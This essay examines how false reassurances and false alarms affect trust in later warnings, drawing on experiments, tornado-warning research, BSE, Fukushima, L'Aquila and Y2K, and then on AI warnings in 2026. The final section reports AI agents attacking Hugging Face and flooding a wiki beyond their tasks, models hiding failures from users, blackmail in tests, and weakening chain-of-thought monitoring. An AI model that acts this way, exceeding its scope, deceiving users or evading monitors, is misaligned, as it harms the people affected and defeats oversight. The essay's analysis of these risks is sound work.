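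| Adviser | Credibility, record unknown | Credibility, known to be right | Credibility, known to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3.54 | 4.41 | 2.39 |
| Hesitant | 3.20 | 4.27 | 2.98 |

Being exposed as wrong lowered trust in the confident adviser by 1.15 points, and being confirmed as right raised it by 0.87. For the hesitant adviser, the loss was only 0.22 and the gain was 1.07. The common claim that trust is easier to lose than to gain therefore held only for the confident adviser, and not by much. In this experiment, how much trust an adviser lost depended heavily on how confident the adviser had sounded beforehand. These are comparisons between groups over five photographs, so they are weak evidence of how an institution gains or loses trust over years.

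When participants could not check an adviser's accuracy, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards a hesitant one's, whether or not the advice was good. They were somewhat sceptical of the confident adviser, whom they rated lower than an adviser with a proven record. But they still followed a confident adviser with an unknown record about as closely as one they knew to be right.

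Confidence also discouraged people from checking. When people had to pay for feedback, they bought it for an average of 1.58 of the five photographs if the adviser was hesitant and 0.63 if the adviser was confident. People who never paid moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser's advice and 42% of the way towards a hesitant adviser's. Among those who did pay, the adviser's confidence made no difference. Participants chose whether to pay, so this contrast may partly reflect other differences between people who check and people who don't.

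By these numbers, advisers have an incentive to overclaim. For an adviser who is right half the time, sounding hesitant earns an average rating of about 3.6 and sounding confident earns 3.4 if everyone checks, but if nobody checks, hesitant advice earns 3.20 and confident advice 3.54. Sounding confident is therefore better unless more than about 60% of listeners check, and people in the experiment bought feedback only about 22% of the time. Checking an AI company's claim about its model would be much harder for outsiders than giving up a lottery ticket for feedback, so a developer that overclaims may keep its credibility for a long time, at least with non-specialists.

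### Speakers with something to gain

The advisers in the guessing game had no stake in what participants decided, but AI developers usually do. According to a long-standing theory in social psychology, people decide whether to accept a message partly by asking why the speaker is taking that position. Experiments in the 1970s supported this for listeners who already knew of pressures that might bias the speaker. A listener would need to reason this way to give extra weight to a warning from a known optimist.

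Speakers seem to anticipate how listeners will react. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) ran an experiment on a joint venture in which only the leader knew how profitable an investment was likely to be. Each person's investment was worth more if others invested too, and investing was often better for the leader than for the followers. The leader could recommend investing but couldn't prove that the advice was sound. To protect their credibility, leaders sometimes held back from recommending investment even when doing so might have been profitable. This supports the idea from reputation theory that wanting to be believed later can restrain a speaker now. A company might show similar restraint if it expected its customers to remember, though it faces much larger temptations.

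Neither result covers an optimist whose reassurance has already failed and who then warns of something worse.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Research on automated alarms comes closer to a direct test, because a silent alarm in effect reassures its user. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, separate compliance, the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing while it is silent. A perfectly rational user's compliance should depend only on how often the alarm is right when it sounds, and reliance only on how often it is right when it is silent. If people behaved this way, a missed danger would make them less willing to trust silence but no less willing to obey the next alarm.

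Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared false alarms with misses in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* and found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance. If the same pattern held for AI developers, a false reassurance would make people doubt the next reassurance but barely change their response to the next warning. However, a system that misses many dangers can also make people somewhat less willing to obey its alarms. A more important limitation is that users have no reason to question an alarm's motives or honesty, but a company's error gives people reason to question both.

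LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested how false alarms affect people deciding whether to salt roads. The analysis covered 354 of the 388 students recruited. Each played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and failing to salt on a freezing night incurred a $5,000 penalty. Students could win a few real dollars for doing well. Most of them had a computer program that advised salting whenever the chance of a freeze passed a set threshold. On average, the best policy was to salt whenever that chance was at least 20%.

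LeClerc gave different groups different thresholds. A low threshold produced many false alarms, and a high one produced fewer. But a high threshold also meant that the program more often advised against salting on a night that then froze, which is a false reassurance. The number of such nights follows from LeClerc's figures, since the roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights in every group:

| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salting | False alarms / all warnings | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
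|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 / 56 | 0 of 18 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 / 45 | 2 of 18 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 / 30 | 6 of 18 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 / 15 | 11 of 18 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The last column compares students' decisions with those of a group that got no advice, so a score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence on average. With the 40% threshold, the program wrongly advised against salting on 11 nights, yet students trusted it at least as much as the programs that missed far fewer freezes. They seem to have minded false alarms more than false reassurances, at least when asked how much they trusted the program. But their decisions were no closer to its advice than the decisions of people who had never seen it.

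Both kinds of error varied between groups, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The compliance score also combines responses to advice to salt and advice not to salt, and students may mainly have stopped following the advice not to salt, which would be a loss of reliance, as in the research on alarms. The differences in trust are also small. The choice of threshold explains about 3% of the variation in students' trust and about 11% of the variation in compliance.

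*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) concludes that very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly affect compliance or decision quality. People can still lose patience with advice that looks wasteful. In an earlier version of the game, in which nearly 60% of the program's warnings were false alarms, students followed its advice for only three nights on average before abandoning it.

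### Tornado warnings in the field

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. If false alarms make people ignore warnings, that should show in how they behave when a real tornado comes.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used casualty records from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas with different false alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The records don't show who heard a warning or whether they took shelter, and areas with more false alarms might also differ in ways that the comparison missed.

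For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people in 17 places, within a month of a tornado or a false alarm there. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, but the simple correlations were very weak, and only about 11% of the households approached took part.

A county's false alarm ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, even though most of the areas had a true ratio above 50%. If false alarms discourage action by teaching people that warnings are unreliable, people should have noticed them. Perhaps residents react to false alarms without consciously counting them, or perhaps something else about these counties explains both the false alarms and the lack of action.

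The same interviews suggest why a false alarm may do little harm. When asked, 41% of people described a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen as predicted, such as a storm that weakened. Another 35% described it as a warning given without good cause, and some of them talked of forecasters lying. Trainor and colleagues point out that most people brought up blame without being asked. Like the people who judged the witnesses, many cared whether the speaker had good grounds as well as whether they turned out to be right.

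Other field studies find little or no effect. Trainor and colleagues cite earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes in which false alarms did not noticeably change behaviour. LeClerc mentions an analysis of hurricane evacuations in which most people who had left home unnecessarily would leave again in a later emergency. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States, where most American tornado deaths occur. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings people had received predicted whether they said they had acted on a warning.

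People who believed that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action. Each additional percentage point in their estimate of the false alarm ratio was associated with about 0.8% higher odds of reporting action, so an estimate 25 points higher was associated with about 22% higher odds. When Lim and colleagues asked respondents how a false alarm would affect them, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, while 38% agreed that they would second-guess them. After a false alarm, respondents mainly reported relief and gratitude, and anger did not rise significantly.

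These answers are self-reported, and people who ignored a siren may be reluctant to admit it. A false tornado warning also often comes with a frightening storm, which could remind people that tornadoes are a real danger in their area. When an AI researcher warns of a catastrophe that doesn't happen, people have no comparable experience of a near miss, so false alarms about AI might be more damaging than false alarms about tornadoes.

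False reassurance is harder to study in the field because forecasters miss fewer tornadoes than they wrongly predict. The closest study is *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), which surveyed people about the accuracy of their local warnings, their trust in the National Weather Service, and how they would respond to a hypothetical tornado warning. A 2013 presentation by Ripberger and colleagues under the same title used an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. People who thought the system made more errors trusted the service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say that they would take shelter. According to Lim and colleagues' summary, both false alarms and missed events contributed to this.

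This is the best evidence here that failing to warn of one danger can weaken a later warning, but it does not establish cause and effect. People who already distrust the service may remember more of its mistakes, and what they say they would do in an imagined emergency may differ from what they would do in a real one. Ripberger and colleagues did compare their survey with official records, and found that perceptions of accuracy partly reflected real experience, along with knowledge and demographic characteristics.

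### Does stating uncertainty protect credibility?

If confidence makes errors more damaging, speakers could protect themselves by saying how sure they are. LeClerc tested this in the road-salting game by showing some groups the probability of a freeze alongside the program's advice. For students whose program used the best threshold, 20%, this raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20. It also cut the average expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991, almost halfway to the lowest achievable cost of $920. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, but that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

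Raising the program's threshold from 20% to 30% to reduce false alarms, without showing probabilities, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. In this game, seeing how uncertain a warning was helped people more than getting somewhat fewer warnings.

Current American tornado warnings outline an area on a map without giving the probability of a tornado. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports two experiments with similar results. People understood the danger better and trusted the warning more when it included the probability, although colour-coding led to several misunderstandings.

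Stating a probability can also make people less cautious. In an earlier road-salting experiment by LeClerc, salting was worth the cost whenever the chance of a freeze was about 17% or more. When the chance was only slightly above that threshold, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. They seem to have thought a one-in-five chance was too low to act on. Many of the AI dangers that worry researchers are estimated to be unlikely but would do enormous harm. A developer that honestly reports a 2% chance of disaster might keep its credibility and still leave people too relaxed, so it would probably need to explain what action a 2% chance justifies.

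Probabilities about AI are also much harder to check than weather forecasts. After 60 nights, a student had some idea of whether forecasts of a 30% chance of freezing were accurate. Nobody can compare a developer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe with a record of similar cases, so the number may look more precise than the evidence justifies.

### How real listeners compare with the Bayesian listener

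The Bayesian example predicted that a false alarm would weaken a speaker's next warning more than a false reassurance would. Research on automated alarms supports this prediction. The trust ratings in the road-salting game are also consistent with it, although that experiment varied both errors together. Field studies of tornado warnings give it less support, since several find that false alarms do little harm. Lim and colleagues even found that people who perceive more false alarms take more action. A Bayesian listener could behave this way if each false alarm also raised their estimate of how common the danger is, but the survey did not measure those estimates.

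As predicted, listeners also seem to judge a speaker more harshly for a groundless reassurance than for an honest mistake, both in the witness experiments and in the guessing game's credibility ratings. How far they act on that judgment is less certain, because the extra penalty for confidence did not affect how much the adviser swayed participants. People depart from the ideal most clearly when they can't check the advice. Participants could reasonably have assumed that a confident adviser was more likely to be right, but a careful listener would also have allowed for bluster. Participants barely did so in their behaviour, and they were less willing to pay to find out.

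The evidence conflicts mainly on how missed dangers affect trust. After an automated alarm misses a danger, people can stop relying on its silence as a sign of safety but still respond when it sounds. People who think the weather service has missed tornadoes appear to trust it less overall, and say they would be less likely to act on its warnings. An AI company is probably more like the weather service, because people judge its competence and honesty as well as its error rate. If so, its false reassurances could undermine its later warnings more than the alarm experiments suggest.

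## What followed false reassurance in other fields?

Experiments can isolate a single error, but they can't show the effects of years of false reassurance from a government. Several governments have wrongly told people for years that they were safe, and inquiries and courts later worked out what officials knew at the time. Their findings are fairly good evidence that reassurance leads people to neglect safeguards. The evidence that people then ignore warnings is much weaker, partly because hardly anyone had measured trust beforehand. In two cases, authorities that had given false reassurance later issued a warning, and people acted on it.

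### British beef

In 1986 British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease that spread among cattle through feed containing the remains of other cattle. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. In 1989 a committee led by the zoologist Richard Southwood judged that the risk to people was remote, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong.

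Ministers mostly repeated the first half of the committee's assessment, that the risk was remote. In May 1990, after a pet cat died of a disease similar to BSE, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the press. In December 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, used the words "no conceivable risk" in a television interview about beef. A remote risk is still conceivable, so he claimed more than the committee had, and this was an overclaim even if beef was safe.

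Lord Phillips's public inquiry into BSE reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. The inquiry still concluded that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake".

The government banned the feed in 1988, and in 1989 it banned brain, spinal cord and other risky parts of cattle from human food. The inquiry concluded that people did not carry out these measures rigorously enough, partly because many of them believed that BSE did not threaten human life. In 1995 government inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses meant for human consumption. Beef was thought to be safe largely because of the 1989 ban, but a slaughterhouse worker who had heard only that beef was safe had little reason to cut carefully.

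On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain. Government scientists thought the first patients had probably caught it before the 1989 ban. Most of the reassurance came after that ban, so complacency is a better explanation for the lax enforcement than for the deaths.

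Smith, Young and Gibson were already surveying meat-eaters in central Scotland when the BSE news broke. They questioned 50 of the same people again within three days and concluded that the scare had reduced trust in sources of information (*How now, mad-cow?*, 1999). This allowed a before-and-after comparison, but the sample was small and the second survey took place at the height of a panic. Nearly three years later, a poll for the Cabinet Office found that most people did not trust the government to tell the truth about food safety, although 86% were confident in the food they ate (*Government not trusted on food safety*, Farmers Weekly, 1999). Without an earlier figure, nobody can say how much of the distrust came from BSE.

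The psychologist Neil Coulson surveyed students about what makes a source of information trustworthy and found that having been right in the past mattered most. Goddard, in *Homophobia and mad cows*, reports that Coulson also found that people worried about genetically modified food were less likely to trust the government for information after BSE. Because the government's message on such food was mainly that it was safe, this suggests that people discount the next reassurance, but doesn't show that they discount the next warning.

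In March 1996 the British government, after years of reassuring people about beef, issued a warning, and people believed it. Beef sales fell within days, and the European Union banned exports of British beef a week later. Anyone who knew how reluctant ministers were to alarm the public had good reason to take the warning seriously. But this is an imperfect test of whether false reassurance makes people doubt later warnings, because it was from this warning that people learned the earlier reassurances were wrong.

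In December 1997, the government issued a separate warning by banning the sale of beef on the bone. Its scientific advisers put the chance that this meat would cause even one human case in the following year at about 5%. Many farmers and shoppers thought the ban absurd, and the government lifted it two years later. Distrust may have contributed to their reaction, but a different party was in power by the time of the ban, and the risk was so tiny that even someone who fully trusted the advisers could have objected.

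Claims that AI is safe, like the claims about beef, can leave out the safeguards that safety depends on. A developer may call a model safe when it means safe with filters and monitors in place, and staff who hear only the short version have less reason to check the filters. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers shows why filters need checking, although nothing suggests that reassurance caused it.

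### Japan's nuclear plants

The closest thing to an official statement of Japan's confidence in nuclear power came in 1992, when the government's Nuclear Safety Commission described severe accidents as practically impossible from an engineering standpoint and left further precautions to the power companies. In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the head of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, describes a widespread assumption that Japan's plants were "so safe that an accident of this magnitude was simply unthinkable". The companies accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it.

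TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, reviewed its own mistakes after the accident (TEPCO, 2012). Its tsunami specialists had taken the highest wave on record to be 3.1 metres, from 1960, and thought that preparing for 5.7 metres left a generous margin. But the written records covered only a few centuries. A trial calculation had produced a figure of 15.7 metres, and the oldest reactors stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea. The parliamentary commission on the accident found in 2012 that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power.

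A severe accident began at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011. The fuel in three reactors melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could have foreseen and prevented.

TEPCO stopped adding measures against severe accidents in 2002. In its review, the company admitted to complacency, but also to fears that complacency alone can't explain. Staff worried that new measures would suggest to local people that the existing plants were unsafe, and would strengthen the anti-nuclear movement. They also worried about lawsuits, and had a latent fear that they would have to shut the plants until the measures were ready. They thought that disclosing studies of tsunami risk could force an immediate shutdown.

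Complacency makes a safeguard seem less valuable. In this case, the earlier reassurance also made safeguards more expensive. Suppose that waterproof backup power costs $50 million, and that admitting the need for it would cost another $500 million in lost revenue and legal fees. A company that values the equipment at $300 million will refuse it, even though it understands the danger. An AI developer that has called its model aligned could face a similar problem, because announcing a new safeguard invites people to ask why the old model didn't need one. This isn't inevitable, though, since Anthropic has publicly raised its own risk ratings.

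In a review ten years on, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) describes another part of the problem as "homework". The regulator set a list of requirements, the operator completed it, and everyone treated a pass as proof of safety. The alternative was to set the objective of protecting residents from harm and let the operator work out how. Homework-style rules can be strict and still miss a danger that nobody thought to list. An AI developer can easily make the same mistake by treating a pass on a fixed set of tests as proof of safety.

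Nuclear safety in Japan had other weaknesses too. The IAEA points to divided responsibilities among the regulators, and the parliamentary commission found collusion between them and the industry. These would have been dangerous even if nobody had called the plants safe. The public also wasn't fully convinced by the reassurance. *Toward a Robust and Resilient Society* (2013), a white paper from Japan's science ministry, MEXT, cites a January 2010 poll in which half of respondents were anxious about the safety of things like genetically modified food and nuclear power. Staff at the companies and regulators most needed to doubt the reassurance.

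The white paper also compares polls on trust in scientists. In two polls in 2010, 76% and 85% of people found scientists' statements trustworthy or fairly trustworthy. In three polls between May 2011 and early 2012, 64% to 67% did. Some of the fall may be noise, since the two 2010 polls differed by nine points with no accident between them. People might also have blamed scientists for failing to predict the earthquake.

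After the 2011 earthquake and the Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan's science ministry (MEXT) concluded that the public had lost confidence in scientists and engineers generally. *Examining Public Trust in Risk-Managing Organizations After a Major Disaster* (2015) disputes this, using surveys of 1,192 people in 2008 and 1,138 in 2012 about the organisations responsible for different hazards. Trust fell in those that dealt with earthquakes and nuclear accidents, but for many other hazards it held steady or rose. People apparently blamed the organisations connected with the disaster rather than experts as a whole. The damage to future AI warnings would depend largely on whether people blamed one developer or the whole field for false reassurance.

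Neither set of surveys covered how people would respond to a new warning. Lower trust may even be useful, because people who trust the authorities highly sometimes prepare less for disasters.

### Lucas on economic depressions

Robert Lucas, a Nobel prize-winning economist at the University of Chicago, told the American Economic Association in January 2003 that macroeconomics had succeeded. "Its central problem of depression prevention has been solved, for all practical purposes", he said, and had been for decades. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a claim that alignment is solved. Lucas used it to argue that economists should spend their effort elsewhere, and Garriga-Alonso drew a similar conclusion about speculative alignment work in 2025.

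Lucas supported the argument with an estimate of what people would pay to be rid of ordinary economic ups and downs. As a share of their spending, it is roughly

½ × γ × σ²

where σ is the typical gap between spending and its long-run trend, and γ measures how much people dislike risk. With σ at 0.032 and γ at 1, the answer is about 0.0005, or a twentieth of one percent. Better tax policy could plausibly gain far more than that.

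The value of σ came from American data after 1947, a period without a depression. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year of a slump that cuts everyone's spending by 10%. By the same method, people would give up about another 0.2% of their spending to remove that risk, roughly four times as much as for ordinary fluctuations. Lucas could fairly reply that he took existing policy as given and asked what improving it would add. But the estimate is then reasonable only if existing policy had removed the danger of a slump, which was the claim in question. Economists in 2003 had some reason to doubt that, since Japan had stagnated for a decade after a financial crash.

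The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 cut American output by about 4% and raised unemployment to 10%. In the 1930s, output had fallen by more than a quarter, and about a quarter of workers had lost their jobs. Lucas was therefore arguably right about the United States, because the government and the central bank knew how to stop a crash from becoming a depression. But they needed enormous emergency measures to do it, and Greece, which had fewer options, lost about a quarter of its output.

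It's hard to name anything that people left undone because of the speech. American regulators let banks take too much risk, but many of the decisions behind that came before the speech. For example, Congress had exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation in 2000. No survey seems to have tracked public trust in economists from before the speech until after the crash. The case shows how an expert can mistake a long quiet period for a solved problem, but it is poor evidence that the speech did any harm.

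### The week before the L'Aquila earthquake

In early 2009, hundreds of small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a local technician frightened people with unproven predictions of a large one. Italy's Civil Protection Department, the national emergency agency, convened a panel of scientists there on 31 March. The head of the agency described the meeting, in a phone call recorded by investigators, as a media operation to calm the public. But according to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out.

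In a television interview before the meeting, the agency's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said the scientific community had told him there was no danger because the small shocks were discharging energy. He agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. The physics was wrong. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases as much energy as about 2,800 magnitude 4 earthquakes, so a few small shocks release only a tiny fraction of that energy.

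A swarm of small earthquakes makes a large one somewhat more likely. Suppose it raises the chance in the coming week from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. An official who says there is no danger will be right 999 times out of 1,000, but will have told people to relax when they have more reason than usual to be careful.

The large earthquake struck at 3.32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. Smaller shocks had woken the city a few hours earlier, and many local families traditionally spent the rest of the night outdoors after such shocks. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon whose wife and daughter died, later said that the official reassurance had persuaded him to keep his family inside. This is the most direct evidence of complacency in any of the cases, because the safeguard meant only an uncomfortable night and people could say why they had given it up. But grief and hindsight may have affected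 their memories, and many others would have been asleep indoors whatever officials had said.

In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientific experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the experts, who had mostly hedged. It left De Bernardinis, the official who had told the public that there was no danger, with a suspended two-year sentence. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

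AI companies run the same risk when they summarize a long system card in a headline or an executive's remark, because most readers never see the hedges in the original. The timing is less comparable, because the people of L'Aquila found out within a week that the reassurance was wrong, while a false claim about a model's goals might go undetected for years.

Nobody measured trust in the agency before and after the L'Aquila earthquake, but a later warning provided a rough test. In January 2013, after a moderate earthquake in Garfagnana, in Tuscany, the agency passed on a warning that more shocks could follow. Thousands of people spent the night outside their homes, though no large earthquake came. Their response shows that a disastrous false reassurance doesn't always stop people from acting on the next warning. It doesn't prove that people trusted the agency as much as before, since the memory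 of L'Aquila had also made earthquakes more frightening.

### The year 2000 problem

To save memory, many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year. In 2000 such a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 0 − 65, or minus 65. Engineers could easily demonstrate the danger in advance by setting a test machine's clock forward. Some programs failed before 2000. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued a supplier over tills that crashed when customers paid with cards expiring in 2000.

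Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars on Y2K repairs, by common estimates, and the failures that remained were mostly small. The United States lost information from some spy satellites for a few days. In Sheffield, a hospital computer got mothers' ages wrong and gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect results from a test for Down's syndrome. Many people now remember Y2K as a hoax.

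The Year 2000 computer bug was real, but some of the spending to fix it was probably unnecessary. Countries that did much less, such as Italy and Russia, also avoided disaster, although they used software that others had repaired, and some relied less on computers.

If people mistake a danger that was fixed for a false alarm, they will distrust the next warning from someone who was right. This could easily happen with AI. Someone who sees only Anthropic's newer models, trained in a way that all but ended blackmail in the company's tests, might conclude that the original warning was hype. And if companies keep badly aligned models under control with monitoring and isolation, the same confusion will make someone who said alignment was solved appear to have been right.

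### Reassurances that held

People remember the four reassurances because of what followed them. If officials gave 1,000 reassurances and 980 held, a historian who studied only the 20 disasters would find a false reassurance before each one, and might conclude that reassurance is extremely dangerous even though only 2% failed. To learn whether even those 20 did any harm, the historian would need to compare them with similar disasters where officials had said nothing, and see whether people there were better prepared.

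Choosing cases by their outcome is less of a problem for evidence about how people made decisions. TEPCO's account of its fears, the slaughterhouse inspections and the L'Aquila testimony all show that reassurance can weaken safeguards, although they can't show how often it does. Each also has its own weakness. TEPCO, for example, was under heavy pressure in 2012 to admit some fault, and a company in that position may prefer to blame its culture rather than its budget.

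Reassurances that turn out to be correct attract little attention. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that built it, answered that cosmic rays have been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harming the planet. The collider has since run for years, and few people now think about the episode. CERN could point to an enormous natural record of such collisions, but AI developers have no comparable record for models more capable than any yet built.

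A reassurance can also be correct and still fail to persuade people. In 1998 a paper in *The Lancet*, which the journal later retracted, suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The British government correctly said that the vaccine was safe, but uptake in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Commentators often blame the memory of BSE, though the paper and the press coverage might explain the fall without it. If BSE did contribute, the earlier overclaim made people doubt a true reassurance. Optimists about alignment would have the same reason to worry about overclaims, which could make people doubt their reassurances even if they turn out to be right.

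## Why were the AI warnings of 2026 believed by some and dismissed by others?

In September 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that AI was improving faster than anyone could make it safe. Five months earlier, Anthropic had called one of its models its best-aligned to date. The episode is therefore a rough test of whether claims of progress weaken later warnings. Polls found that most Americans were worried about AI. The best-known critics who dismissed the warnings pointed mainly to money, party politics, and the fact that the companies giving the warnings also sell the technology.

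### What the companies warned about

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been a leading supporter of faster development. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that developers might have to pace themselves.

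Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement and published a fuller technical explanation on 6 September. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes two ways to train a model to behave well. The first is to reward the model for following written principles, which works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face respected one limit by not tricking people into helping them, but they did other things that went against the spirit of their training. The second is to steer the model towards the better-behaved parts of the human writing it learned from. This may not keep working under intensive training on very difficult goals, because the model can learn to bend its well-meaning reasoning to suit the goal.

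Neither method is reliable enough alone, so OpenAI also reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this check is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any. Pachocki concluded that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

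In the same essay, Pachocki called OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both statements could be true, and Anthropic had made a similar pair of claims about Claude Mythos Preview in April. But Pachocki gave no figure for the improvement, and weaker monitoring makes any improvement harder to measure. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 8 of them. A new model misbehaves in 8, but the monitor catches only 4. The developer would see misbehaviour fall by half when it had fallen by only a fifth.

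Pachocki also distinguishes goal alignment (whether a model tries to do what people ask) from value alignment (whether it acts on good principles in unfamiliar situations). The essay treats value alignment as more important in the long run but doesn't specify which of the two had improved in Astra.

On 5 September OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not told the public about an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

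On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more kinds of misbehaviour from the previous six months and promised to report such cases more often. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) quotes CNN's account of them. One unreleased model wrote in its working notes that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots. During training, some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol gave instructions to invent information that would hide failures from the user. OpenAI also repeated Pachocki's sentence about alignment and monitoring, this time as the company's view of the whole industry.

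Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right to say people at Anthropic believed AI could kill all humans. Hubinger put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. This was consistent with his view the previous November, when he called alignment a hard, unsolved problem.

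Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown four days later. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet.

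The essay proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. In November Amodei added principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

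### How Trump responded

President Trump's position on AI safeguards changed less between September and November than the headlines suggest. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reports that on 13 September he warned against slowing AI down but was not against some guardrails. The next day he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In November he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", provided that regulation didn't leave the United States far behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (Reuters, 2026) adds that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, but it was unclear how far he would go. He still said the risks were manageable, so his remark to CBS doesn't show that the warnings had persuaded him.

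Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports this as a criticism of their business sense. But if strong regulation would ruin these companies, their request for it would be a reason to take them more seriously.

Some of the administration's allies thought people had manufactured the alarm. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had already described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the coming elections and competition from open-source AI. Basu also notes that Trump had used the word "hoax" for climate change, the Russia investigation and the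 rising cost of living. Someone who uses the word so widely may be reacting more to who is giving the warning than to the evidence about AI. None of these arguments depends on whether anyone exaggerated progress on alignment.

### Who drove the backlash online?

Coxon's resignation thread had 173 million views by late September. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) examined what followed, using keyword searches to collect over 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that attacked people who warned about AI. Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism, a charitable movement that funds much AI safety work, a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety with the "woke left", criticised the evaluator METR, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

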